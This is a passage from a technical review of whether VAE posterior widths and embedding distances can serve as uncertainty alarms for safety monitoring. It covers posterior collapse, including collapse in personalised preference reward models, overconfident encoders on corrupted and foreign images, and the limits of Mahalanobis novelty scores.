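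*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) connects collapse to a dispute in psychometrics that began in the 1920s over whether test scores can determine a person's general intelligence. A model with p measurements and m factors also has p noise terms, so it has m + p unknowns but only p observed numbers. Peeters concludes that collapse is a characteristic of the models, not of how people train them. Indeterminacy is connected to collapse, but it comes in degrees. For example, a posterior variance of 0.25 leaves z uncertain but is far from collapse.

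His analysis also implies that more measurements help prevent collapse, which is consistent with the linear threshold. Suppose a factor contributes a variance of 0.3 to a sensor whose own noise has variance 0.5, while the model assumes s² = 1. With one sensor, λ is 0.8 and the factor collapses. A second sensor that shares the factor raises λ to 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the model starts to use the factor.

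These explanations are compatible. A model above the threshold needs a different noise level or KL weight, and longer training will not fix it. Collapse can still happen below the threshold because of how the model was trained or because its decoder doesn't need the code.

### Measuring collapse

The usual measure is the number of active units, which Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov introduced in 2016. A unit, or latent dimension, is active if its posterior mean has a variance above 0.01 across the dataset. In the three-direction example the variances are 0.75, 0.33 and 0, so two units are active.

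Under another criterion, a dimension is collapsed if its KL stays below a small tolerance for nearly all inputs. Song and colleagues object that some inputs need more latent information than others, and propose a tolerance that varies with the input. But they deliberately do not specify its form, so a developer cannot apply it as a test.

A third measure is mutual information, how much a sampled code reduces uncertainty about which input produced it. It equals the average KL in the linear example, but the two can differ. If an encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 for every input, the KL is about 1.8 but the mutual information is zero, so the posterior is as useless to a monitor as one that equals the prior.

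Active units and mutual information can also disagree. In one of the Fashion-MNIST comparisons by Song and colleagues, the share of active units rose from 13% to 95% while mutual information rose only from 3.84 to 3.86. Nearly all the models they tested on that dataset scored between 3.8 and 4.0, so the estimate may have reached a ceiling. The few dimensions active at the start may also have already identified each image. Reconstruction quality is not a reliable guide either. Demisse trained two models with autoregressive decoders that scored almost the same, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, although one decoder was 6.2 times as sensitive to the latent code as the other.

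Clapham and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training 180 models across four architectures, three image datasets, five regularisation strengths and three random seeds. For each dimension, they estimated the entropy of the posterior mean, which measures how unpredictable the mean is across the dataset. They then looked for a gap between a cluster of near-constant dimensions and the rest, and found one in 96 models. Across the roughly 5,900 dimensions in those models, the entropy criterion disagreed with the active-units rule on 52, fewer than 1%. The cut-off of 0.01 works because the gap is so wide that almost any value inside it gives the same answer.

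This settles how to count collapsed dimensions in models that have a clear split. It is less informative about the other 84 models, which had no such split. Both criteria use only the posterior mean, and neither separates active dimensions from mixed ones or measures whether σ changes with the input. A model could therefore have 100% active units and the same posterior width for every input, as the linear model does whenever all its directions are above the threshold.

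### What a collapsed dimension still contains

Clapham and colleagues also found that collapsed dimensions still contain information about the input. They rescaled the posterior means so that every dimension had the same variance, then trained simple classifiers on them to predict what an image showed. The effects were largest for the identifiable VAE, a variant whose encoder and prior also receive the image's label. On smallNORB, a set of toy photographs, classifiers using only its active dimensions were 63.8% accurate. Adding the collapsed dimensions raised accuracy to 96.7%, while adding the same number of noise dimensions instead gave 61.2%.

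That encoder receives the label, so it might simply have passed the label along. Two further results suggest that this is not the full explanation. First, the collapsed dimensions also helped to predict properties independent of the label. On dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, they raised accuracy in predicting the shape's size from 41.0% to 51.2%. Second, an ordinary VAE with a weighted KL term, which never received labels, also retained content in its collapsed dimensions when it had many spare dimensions. Of its 128 dimensions, 118 had collapsed, and predictions of the shape from those 118 were correct 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This second result comes from a single trained model.

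In a collapsed dimension, class information survives only in the means, which differ by around 0.01 between classes, while sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1. Classifiers that used sampled codes from the collapsed dimensions performed at chance. The decoder also receives sampled codes, so these dimensions are useless to it. An alarm based on σ can't use them either, but a monitor that reads the rescaled means could.

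### Variational Preference Learning and the swap test

Collapse also occurs in models of human preferences, where it disadvantages particular people. A conventional reward model learns one scoring function from many people's choices between pairs of responses, so it favours the majority where people disagree. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), a method by Poddar and colleagues, instead uses a latent variable z for each user. The encoder takes a small set of one user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian over z, and the reward model scores a response from the prompt, the response and z. The probability that the user prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

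*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested VPL with two Llama language models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The simplest dataset, Pets, has one prompt and two types of user, who agree on the best and worst animal but disagree about dogs and cats. The harder datasets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, have varied prompts and two or four types of simulated user, each of whom judges responses by one value, such as helpfulness or honesty.

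On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units with either language model at any of three KL weights. When Kim and Kim replaced the encoder's z with random noise from the prior, the reward model predicted users' choices about as well as before, so VPL had become a conventional reward model that ignored z.

KL pressure doesn't seem to explain the pattern on UF-P-2. Both models collapsed at the smallest KL weight, where the pull towards the prior is weakest, and had about 90% active units at a weight ten times larger. Kim and Kim suggest two other causes: noisy feedback and the difficulty of compressing text make the code unstable early on, so the reward model learns to ignore it, and the prompt and response contain enough information to predict most choices without the code.

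The swap test shows most clearly what collapse means here. It creates a fictitious opposite for each user in Pets by exchanging the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison. An encoder that has learned anything about preferences should distinguish the two. In the collapsed model, which used the larger language model, the differences in both mean and log-variance shrank to zero during training, so each user and their opposite received the same posterior. In the healthy model, which used the smaller language model, the mean changed sign while the log-variance stayed the same.

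The swap test needs no user-type labels, and its correct result is known in advance, but it tests only the mean. The healthy model's unchanged variance is reasonable because reversed choices contain as much evidence as the originals, but this result doesn't show whether the variance responds to anything else. To test that, one could give the encoder fewer or contradictory comparisons and check whether the variance rises.

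Kim and Kim based their repair, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), on the healthy pattern. An extra training loss pushes the means for a user and that user's fictitious opposite in opposite directions and keeps their log-variances aligned. A sequence of invertible transformations, called a flow, then gives the posterior a more flexible shape. Finally, z scales and shifts the reward model's internal representation of the prompt and response, which makes z harder to ignore. The table gives accuracy in predicting preferences at the middle KL weight, with the share of active units in brackets.

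| Data | Language model | Single reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 3 billion | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
| UF-P-2 | 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| UF-P-4 | 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| UF-P-4 | 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

SPL avoided collapse in every setting of this comparison and gained about five percentage points on UF-P-4. It increased training time by less than 2% and used under half a gigabyte of extra memory. On UF-P-2, VPL already had about 90% active units but was no more accurate than the single reward model, so active units don't guarantee that the code contains anything useful about the user. The swap loss mattered less than the method's name suggests. On UF-P-4 with the larger model, the flow and the conditioning without the swap loss reached 62.1% accuracy and 93% active units, while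 the swap loss alone left the model fully collapsed.

Other evidence on VPL is less direct. Lee and colleagues found it less accurate than a single reward model on three benchmarks, and they attribute its weakness to collapse. On one benchmark with very diverse simulated users, VPL scored 86.6% and the single reward model 90.4%. But a fully collapsed model should roughly match a single reward model, so something else probably contributed. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports that VPL also collapses in simulated robot control. However, its appendix describes an encoder that began to output "not a number" in place of latent means. That is a numerical failure, not convergence to the prior, so it does not replicate the finding.

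### What remedies achieve and cost

The simplest remedy is to give the KL term less weight. In experiments by Song and colleagues, cutting the weight to a tenth raised the share of active units from 6% to 85% on Omniglot, but only from 13% to 22% on Fashion-MNIST. Decoders built to map different codes to different outputs kept 42% of units active on Fashion-MNIST at full KL weight, and up to 80% with a stronger constraint. However, using these decoders restricts the choice of architecture.

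Song and colleagues avoid that restriction by adding a loss. They decode a latent vector, encode the result, and penalise the distance between the new vector and the original, which discourages the decoder from mapping different codes to the same image. On Fashion-MNIST, this gave 41% active units at full KL weight. The 95% mentioned earlier required both this loss and the reduced KL weight.

Demisse changes the sampling step instead. His λ-VAE replaces the usual noise of size σ with noise of size σ^λ, but the KL term still uses σ. The exponent λ is at least 1 and is unrelated to the data variance above. When σ is below 1, a larger λ gives the decoder a less noisy code without increasing the KL term. Active units rose from 14 to 29 of 30 on MNIST and from 339 to 512 of 512 on CIFAR-10, and reconstruction improved. At the strongest setting on Omniglot, however, images generated from draws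 of the prior got worse because the codes no longer matched the prior.

The method creates a further problem for safety monitoring because it pulls all dimensions towards a common σ. It follows from the formula for λ that, in every dimension the method corrects, the noise at that dimension's average σ becomes √(1 − 1/δ), where δ is the method's one tuning parameter. At δ = 1.01, the setting behind the MNIST result, this is about 0.1 however uncertain the dimension was before. The posterior's width could still vary across inputs, but the method clearly isn't designed to make it informative. The method also leaves two possible measures of uncertainty, the σ in the KL term and the much smaller noise that the decoder receives.

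SPL creates a similar problem. After the flow, the posterior is no longer a Gaussian described by a mean and variance, so the encoder's σ is not the width of the final distribution.

Lee and colleagues come closer to making the posterior's width informative. Their encoder produces a Gaussian for each of a user's comparisons and multiplies the Gaussians together, so their precisions (1/σ²) add up. Four comparisons with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.25, and more data always narrows the posterior. In their examples, a user with three comparisons had a wide posterior despite consistent choices. But the formula for the combined variance doesn't include the individual means, so the width isn't guaranteed to reflect whether the comparisons agree. Four comparisons that contradict one another produce the same 0.25 as four that agree, unless the encoder assigns the contradictory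 ones larger variances.

### The effect on an alarm

Under full collapse, μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every input, so the posterior width is always 1 and the KL is always 0. Any threshold on the width therefore flags either every input or none. Every hazardous input ties with every acceptable one, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 when each tie counts as half.

In practice the failure may be harder to notice, because a trained network's outputs are never exactly constant. Suppose σ varies between 0.998 and 1.002 for reasons unrelated to the hazard. A developer can still set a threshold that flags 5% of acceptable inputs, and the false-alarm rate will look correct in testing, but the monitor will miss about 95% of hazards. For VPL, the same failure means the system reports equal confidence about every user and applies the majority's preferences to people who do not share them.

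Selective collapse does less damage to the ranking of inputs. Clapham and colleagues trained a 128-dimensional model on MNIST in which about 11 dimensions did not collapse. If σ rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in all 11, the average σ over all 128 dimensions would rise only from 0.94 to 0.97. As long as σ stays constant in the other 117, the inputs keep the same order and a threshold set for this model still works. Averaging over only the active dimensions makes the change easier to see and removes any noise from the collapsed ones.

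More seriously, the posterior may not respond to a new hazard at all. Training drops the directions in which familiar data vary least, and the hazard may appear in those directions. If one corner of the camera image was always dark during training, it has almost no variance, and a linear model with s² = 1 gives it no latent dimension. An object that later appears in that corner changes neither the mean nor the width of the posterior.

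## Overconfident posteriors on corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

An encoder that has not collapsed can still give the wrong amount of uncertainty. Premise 3 requires the posterior's width to be about right, which is doubtful for two general reasons. First, the encoder's posterior is restricted to a particular shape, which can make its width wrong even for familiar inputs. Second, training does not constrain the encoder's output for unfamiliar inputs.

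### How a factorised Gaussian understates spread

The standard encoder treats the latent dimensions as independent given the input, but they are often dependent in the exact posterior. For example, a wall can look equally bright to a camera whether a strong lamp lights dark paint or a weak lamp lights pale paint. Given only the brightness, lamp strength and paint darkness are both uncertain, but knowing one would nearly determine the other.

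Let the exact posterior give each of these latents a variance of 1, with a correlation ρ of 0.9 between them. Training chooses the encoder's distribution q to minimise KL(q ‖ p), where p is the exact posterior. Statisticians call this order the reverse KL. If q is a factorised Gaussian with the correct mean and variances v₁ and v₂,

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ [ (v₁ + v₂) / (1 − ρ²) − ln v₁ − ln v₂ ] + constant.

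The minimum is at v₁ = v₂ = 1 − ρ² = 0.19, which is the variance of one latent when the other is known. The encoder therefore outputs a σ of 0.44 when the correct value is 1. A ±1.96σ interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but this one contains it only about 61% of the time.

The fitted distribution is too narrow because the reverse KL heavily penalises q for putting probability where p has almost none. A factorised Gaussian with the correct variances would make the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally likely, but under the exact posterior (1, −1) is about 13,000 times less likely. Minimising KL(p ‖ q) would give the correct variance of 1, but it requires averaging over the exact posterior, which is not available.

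The understatement can also make inputs rank in the wrong order of uncertainty, because the correlation between latents can change from one input to the next. If a sharp image leaves two independent latents with a variance of 0.25 each, the encoder can correctly output 0.25. If a worse image leaves them with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the encoder outputs 0.19 for each, so an alarm based on variance would rank the less certain input as safer.

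Training can sometimes avoid the problem by learning different latents. In the wall example, one latent could represent apparent brightness, which the camera measures, and the other could represent the combination of lamp and paint that the camera cannot measure. These two latents are independent in the posterior. The linear VAE of Lucas and colleagues learns independent latents in the same way, so its factorised encoder matches the posterior exactly. With a nonlinear decoder, though, there may be no single choice of latents that works for every input, so the error in a particular VAE has to be measured experimentally.

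### What the encoder outputs away from its training data

The ELBO is computed only on training inputs, so two encoders that agree on those inputs get the same score, however much they disagree elsewhere. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) point out in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* that neural networks extrapolate arbitrarily, so a network that predicts uncertainty is least reliable where there are no training data, which is where its prediction matters most for a safety system. In one of their artificial regression problems, the predicted uncertainty settled at an arbitrary constant outside the training data.

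Many encoders output the logarithm of σ, and a network built from ReLU units, the most common kind, becomes linear far from its training data. Suppose σ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 over one unit of distance at the edge of the data. If it keeps halving with each unit, it reaches 0.0125 four units further out. Another encoder with the same training score might level off at 0.2 or turn upwards and exceed 1. The training data don't determine which of these happens.

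Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato expect a single encoder to produce "confidently wrong posterior inferences" on unfamiliar inputs. But because the encoder extrapolates arbitrarily, its posteriors won't necessarily be narrow, and could happen to widen on the inputs that matter.

### What standard VAEs did with faint, corrupted and foreign images

Catoni and colleagues ran the most direct test, and posterior collapse does not explain their results. On natural images, they measured posterior width only over latents that contributed to reconstruction. On handwritten digits, the typical width was about 0.17, far below the prior's width of 1.

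The first experiment varied image contrast to test whether the posterior matches the prior at zero contrast and narrows as contrast rises. The model was a VAE with 1,800 latents and a linear decoder, trained on 40 × 40-pixel patches of natural scenes. As contrast rose, its posterior means moved away from the prior's mean and differed more between images, as they should. But its variances did not fall, and they did not return to the prior's variance as contrast approached zero. A monitor that relied on these variances would treat the model's inference from a nearly blank patch as confident.

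A second set of experiments used a VAE with five latents, trained on MNIST digits. Catoni and colleagues swapped pixel values between images while keeping each value at its original position, so every pixel kept its usual range of values but the digits disappeared. The VAE's posterior was no wider on these shuffled images, or on images from other datasets, than on real digits. The decoder also reconstructed them as what looked like ordinary digits, so a person inspecting the reconstructions would have had no warning either.

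They also averaged all the digits into one blurry, unreadable image. The VAE gave this image a posterior width of 0.17, and 49% of real digits had wider posteriors, so its width was typical of a real digit.

The chest X-ray experiment is closest to a practical use. Catoni and colleagues trained a VAE with 20 latents on a public collection of 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients, then progressively blurred test images or added pixel noise. The posterior stayed narrow, and its width barely changed, even after the original image was unrecognisable. A hospital that used this width to decide which bad scans to send back to a radiologist would have accepted nearly all of them.

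The last experiment tested ambiguity. For each of the 45 pairs of different digits, it produced a representative image of each digit and blended the two in varying proportions. The posterior should be widest near the middle, where the image could be either digit, but the VAE's posterior was widest there in only 14 pairs. Its width therefore usually failed to reflect aleatoric uncertainty, which in theory it measures best.

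### Why better inference did not fix the width

If the factorised Gaussian caused the overconfidence, a more flexible posterior should reduce it. Catoni and colleagues tried importance-weighted training, which draws several samples from the encoder's posterior and weights each by how well it explains the image. The weighted samples represent a distribution that need not be factorised or Gaussian. With 5, 10 or 50 samples, the uncertainty of the models trained on natural scenes still did not rise at low contrast. This is evidence against the factorised Gaussian as the main cause but doesn't rule it out, because 50 samples may be too few to reshape a distribution over 1,800 latents.

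They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the calculation with a new random set of encoder units disabled each time. The total variance is the average of the encoder's variances plus the variance of its means across repetitions, so the posterior widens when the means differ between repetitions. On digits, this did not correct the width for foreign images, the average image or the blends.

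Catoni and colleagues conclude that the generative model causes the problem, and the two-measurement example shows why this is plausible. There, x = (2z, 0) plus noise, and the exact posterior variance is 0.2 for every input, including the blank input (0, 0). The decoder produces a blank output only when z is near 0, so a blank input is good evidence that z is near 0. The model has no way to represent an object that is present but too faint to see. The natural-scene VAE also has a linear decoder, but its prior is a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian, so its exact posterior width may vary somewhat between inputs.

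A narrow posterior on a blank image can therefore be the correct posterior under an unsuitable model. Nobody computed the exact posteriors in these experiments, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from the encoder and how much from the model. The effect on a monitor is the same either way, but a developer who improves only the encoder may see no benefit.

### Adding a scaling variable

The repair, called the Explaining-Away VAE, adds one positive latent variable s that multiplies the output of the ordinary decoder f, so the predicted image is s·f(z). When s is small, changing z barely alters the image, so the image contains little information about z and the posterior should stay near the prior. A faint image no longer forces z towards 0, because a small s "explains away" the faintness, which gives the model its name.

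For a linear decoder, Catoni and colleagues derive the best posterior variance of each latent:

σ² = 1 / ( 1 + s²v / σ_obs² ),

where σ_obs² is the pixel-noise variance and v measures how strongly the latent affects the image. With v = 4 and a noise variance of 1, as in the two-measurement model, s = 1 gives the familiar 0.2. At s = 0.5 the variance is 0.5, and at s = 0 it is 1, the prior's value.

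A second formula shows what determines s when it is fairly large:

s² ( D + ln s ) ∝ ‖x‖² cos²( x, x̂ ),

where D is the number of latents, ‖x‖ is the image's contrast and x̂ is its reconstruction. The cosine is 1 for a reconstruction that matches the image up to brightness and falls towards 0 as the match gets worse. A faint image and a badly reconstructed one therefore both give a small s and a wide posterior. If the cosine drops from 0.9 to 0.3 at the same contrast, s falls to roughly a third.

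One limitation is that, in a linear model, s depends only on the part of the image the decoder can reproduce, because ‖x‖ times the cosine is the size of the reconstruction. Minimising the loss behind these formulas for the two-measurement model gives the following values.

| Input x | Variance without s | Best s | Variance with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), ordinary | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| (0, 0), blank | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
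| (0, 50), foreign | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| (50, 0), foreign | 0.2 | 13.2 | 0.001 |

The scaling variable widens the posterior for (0, 50), which the standard model could not distinguish from an ordinary input. But the blank input gets the same width, so an alarm based on posterior width cannot separate a strange image from a faint one. For (50, 0), an extreme input of a kind the decoder can reproduce, the posterior becomes far narrower than for any ordinary input.

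In the experiments, the repair corrected most of the failures. On natural scenes, the variance fell as contrast rose, and it reached the prior's value once contrast dropped below the assumed pixel noise. On digits, the posterior widened for shuffled and foreign images. The average digit's posterior had a width of 0.36, and only about one real digit in 10,000 had a wider posterior. On blended digits, the width peaked near the middle in 44 of the 45 pairs. On X-rays, it rose with both blur and noise. The total number of latents stayed the same, and training on natural scenes took 67 hours instead of 62.

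Catoni and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise digits from samples of the latent code. When they received blends, shuffled images or X-rays, the classifiers were less confident with the scaling variable than with the standard VAE, and spread their predictions over more digits.

The results on unfamiliar inputs depend on the training set. A model trained on low-resolution X-rays gave natural images wide posteriors, but for digits and clothing the posteriors were far narrower than the prior, with or without the scaling variable. The scaling variable also made little difference when models trained on natural scenes were given images from other datasets. Even the result for the average X-ray was only a modest success, since 12% of real X-rays had wider posteriors.

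For a harder test, Catoni and colleagues trained models on photographs of ball players, using features from a pretrained image classifier instead of pixels. The scaling variable separated ball players more clearly from desks, clocks and bookcases than from grooms, as a measure of semantic similarity should. But scuba divers had wider posteriors than any of the objects, probably because underwater photographs have such different colours and shapes. The comparison tested for statistical significance across ten models, which doesn't give the false-alarm or miss rate. All the evidence so far comes from images, and Catoni and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work.

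### Other repairs to encoder uncertainty

The scaling variable changes the model and leaves the encoder to learn the right width from familiar data. A more direct approach is to train the encoder on unfamiliar inputs and tell it what to output. Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a noise-contrastive prior. They add Gaussian noise to each training image and include the penalty

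KL( q(z | noisy image) ‖ N(μ, τ²) ),

where μ comes from the clean image's code and τ is a large width that the developer chooses. Clean images still contribute the ordinary ELBO. The encoder should learn to keep the code in place and widen the posterior when an image is noisy.

Their detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 for digits against clothing and for house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs. Likelihood from their ordinary VAE scored 0.035 and 0.057 on the same tests. Perfect detection does not show that the posterior widths were right. The detector's score is the KL divergence from the input's posterior to the wide target, divided by the largest value on noisy training images. The paper's decision rule flags an image as foreign when this ratio is 1 or less, which would mean that foreign images have posteriors close to the wide target. But the paper reports higher ratios for foreign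 images than for familiar ones. If that is correct, their posteriors are further from the wide target, and the detector works for a reason other than the intended widening.

Ran and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian noise doesn't capture the unfamiliar data found in real applications. Noise-contrastive training may also make predictions of the mean less accurate. Segonne and colleagues compared an earlier version of it with eight other methods on 24 regression datasets, some with a deliberate gap in the training data, and it never predicted the mean best. The version for VAEs is different, so it may not have this drawback.

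Using a distribution over encoder weights requires no artificial inputs. When plausible encoders give different means for the same input, their combined posterior widens. If each gives a σ of 0.1 but their means have a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is about 1. Monte Carlo dropout is a version of this that takes little computation. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato sample encoders with a more thorough method and compare the result with a Bayesian VAE that has many decoders but one encoder. The table gives their AUROC values.

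| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | One encoder | Many encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight clothing classes | The two remaining classes | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The extra encoders helped slightly when the datasets were very different, but not when they were similar. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato suggest that a fixed encoder generalises better when the datasets are similar. Their score uses the decoders' disagreement about likelihood, so the comparison doesn't show whether combining the encoders improved the width of the posterior.

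Laplacian autoencoders, which Miani, Warburg and colleagues proposed in 2022, go further and remove the encoder's σ. They place a Gaussian distribution over the network's weights, with less variance in directions where a small change would spoil the fit to the training data. A code's uncertainty is how much it varies when the weights are sampled from that distribution. Miani and colleagues report well-calibrated uncertainty in the latent space and the output. This spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, so in principle it suits an alarm for unfamiliar inputs better than the posterior of a VAE with fixed weights.

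Segonne and colleagues also train on artificial inputs, called pseudo-inputs, but choose them more carefully than by adding noise. Their algorithm starts each pseudo-input at a training point and moves it towards lower data density by gradient descent. The pseudo-inputs end up just outside the data, where the loss pulls the predicted variance towards a high prior value. In their regression problems, this was enough to control the variance further out as well. The method improved the uncertainty estimates but lowered the log-likelihood somewhat, because larger variances reduce it wherever the predictions are good.

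In their VAE, however, the pseudo-inputs are latent codes, and the method corrects the decoder's variance, not the encoder's. A model trained on clothing images still encoded digits among the familiar codes and decoded them as clothing. Segonne and colleagues therefore refitted the encoder on the test images. An image that the decoder cannot reproduce is more probable under a high-variance output, so refitting moves its code into the region where the decoder is uncertain. They report that, with this step, their VAE detected digits better than the hierarchical VAE of Havtorn and colleagues. A run-time monitor would have to do this refitting while the system waits. The method also needs an estimate of the data's density, so Segonne and colleagues warn against using it as a black box. VAEs are a partial exception because the distribution of training codes provides a suitable estimate.

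### Calibrated uncertainty from observed errors

Some models do report calibrated uncertainty in a latent space. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts video of a robot arm from the arm's planned actions. The model generates a compressed, latent version of the video, and a separate network called a probe predicts the probability that each small part of this version is accurate. A part counts as accurate if its error is below a chosen tolerance, which developers can check because the training set contains the real video.

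The probe learns from a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose average is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. One such rule is the Brier score, (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an accurate part and 0 otherwise. If 70% of parts are accurate, the average penalty is 0.21 for predicting 0.7 and 0.25 for overconfidently predicting 0.9. Mei and colleagues found that the probabilities were neither overconfident nor underconfident on a standard set of robot recordings. On a real robot, they could also use the uncertainty to detect unfamiliar conditions, and it remained calibrated when the generated video was poor.

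This is good evidence that a latent space can support a useful uncertainty estimate, but the estimate is not a posterior width. The probe is trained to predict whether each part of the video matched reality, which can be checked, whereas a VAE's encoder can't be trained this way because nobody observes the true z. The scoring rule rewards calibration only on the training distribution, so the probe's calibration under unfamiliar conditions depends on how it extrapolates. For a safety monitor, the real-robot tests therefore matter more than the theory.

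Reward models can use the same approach. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, trained a separate reward model for each user to predict how closely a generated text would match what that user actually wrote. Each model outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the score y, and training minimises

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

For a single example, the best σ² equals the squared error, so the model learns to predict a larger variance where its predictions are worse. Training also gives those examples less influence on the mean. Compared with an ordinary loss, and averaged over five writing tasks, this reduced the share of users for whom the model's scores were nearly useless from 15% to zero. It also reduced the share of prompts on which the model tended to score worse texts higher from 25% to 6%.

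On a headline-writing task, the learned variance had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the prediction error. Rank correlation measures only order, so this result supports using the variance to rank cases but doesn't establish its size, although Zhang and He call it evidence of good calibration. The correlation would still be 0.73 if every variance were a hundred times too small. The variance also describes uncertainty in the predicted score, not in a latent variable for the user. Zhang and He use it only during training. They tried filtering out high-variance predictions at run time, which is close to what a safety monitor would do, but this did not improve the selection of texts.

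## Novelty scores from distances and variances in learned embeddings

A VAE's encoder computes a posterior from the input alone, without comparing it with the training set, so the posterior can stay narrow on a strange image. A monitor can make that comparison by storing the embeddings of familiar inputs and measuring how far a new input's embedding is from them. Most networks, including ordinary classifiers, compute an embedding of each input, usually in the layer just before the output. The embedding is a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features.

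This distance is designed to measure novelty, and it depends on both the input and the reference data the developer chose. It is easy to confuse with the variance that some networks predict along with each embedding. That variance isn't designed to measure novelty and, like the encoder's σ, is computed from the input alone.

### What a predicted variance reports

A probabilistic embedding is an embedding with a variance attached. *URL* (2023), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates for learned representations, compares five probabilistic embedding methods with six other methods. Hedged Instance Embeddings predicts a variance for each input. MCInfoNCE predicts a certainty, whose inverse is used as the uncertainty. HET-XL predicts a full covariance matrix, which can also represent correlations between features.

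MCInfoNCE builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related images nearby embeddings and unrelated images distant ones. If blur has removed the markings that identify a bird, the related image's embedding could lie in several places, and a wide distribution that covers all of them gives a lower loss than a confident wrong guess. The variance should therefore grow with ambiguity. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), a thesis on these methods, presents probabilistic embeddings as provably correct about the aleatoric uncertainty of ambiguous inputs. The standard VAE fell short of this on blended digits.

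As with a VAE's σ, training does not determine an embedding's variance for a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar species. *URL* tests whether uncertainty estimates transfer to new datasets. A variance that transfers well still tracks ambiguity in the new data, but it is not necessarily higher just because the data are new.

Experiments with image classifiers show that a measure of ambiguity is a poor substitute for a measure of novelty. Li and colleagues took familiar images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that human annotators had given more than one valid label. Classifiers were more uncertain about these than about other familiar images. Using that uncertainty to distinguish the ambiguous images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of unfamiliar objects, gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the classifiers were so confident about pictures of striped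 textures, which they had never seen, that detection was close to chance. These scores measured uncertainty about the label, not the variance of an embedding, but any score that accurately measures ambiguity has the same weakness when used to detect novelty.

### Measuring the distance to familiar data

The usual distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much familiar data vary in that direction. Let φ(x) be the embedding of an input, μ_c the average embedding of training class c, and Σ the covariance of the training embeddings around their class averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

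score(x) = min over c of ( φ(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( φ(x) − μ_c ).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that deviates from the nearest class average by 3 in the first feature scores (3/2)² = 2.25. One that deviates by only 1.5 in the second scores (1.5/0.5)² = 9, so the smaller deviation is more suspicious. The squared distance x₁²/5 + x₂² in the earlier two-measurement example is the same formula with one class and the raw measurements as features. In that example, the distance revealed that (0, 50) was unusual, which posterior width could not do.

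A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the closest stored embeddings, or to the k-th closest, so it doesn't assume that each class has a Gaussian distribution. However, the monitor must store and search the reference embeddings, and ImageNet would supply more than a million of them. The Mahalanobis score needs only the class averages and one matrix.

The Mahalanobis score is also a measure of density, because minus half the score is, up to a constant, the log-density of the embedding under the nearest class's Gaussian. The earlier objection to density therefore applies to it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. As they gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary, the model of familiar embeddings got steadily worse while detection of ImageNet-OOD got steadily better.

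### Feature collapse

A distance between embeddings can detect only differences that the embedding preserves. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether the first of two measurements is positive. It doesn't need the second measurement, so the network can drop it and use φ(x) = x₁. The inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 50) then have the same embedding, and no distance can separate them. Researchers call this feature collapse. Unlike posterior collapse, it can affect a highly accurate network whose embedding responds strongly to the input.

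Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching about 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The network could separate cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the dogs' embeddings fell almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They also found unfamiliar classes with low Mahalanobis distances in a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, so the problem remains even with a thousand training classes.

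To estimate how much information the embeddings lose, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign embeddings, which a real monitor would not have. On held-out examples from the harder foreign datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid.

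That claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. If foreign embeddings surrounded the familiar ones, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the centre would. The oracle is therefore a useful estimate of the limit rather than a strict bound, and Li and colleagues describe it as a proxy. The dog example is unaffected, because the Mahalanobis score itself failed there.

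### Finding the informative features

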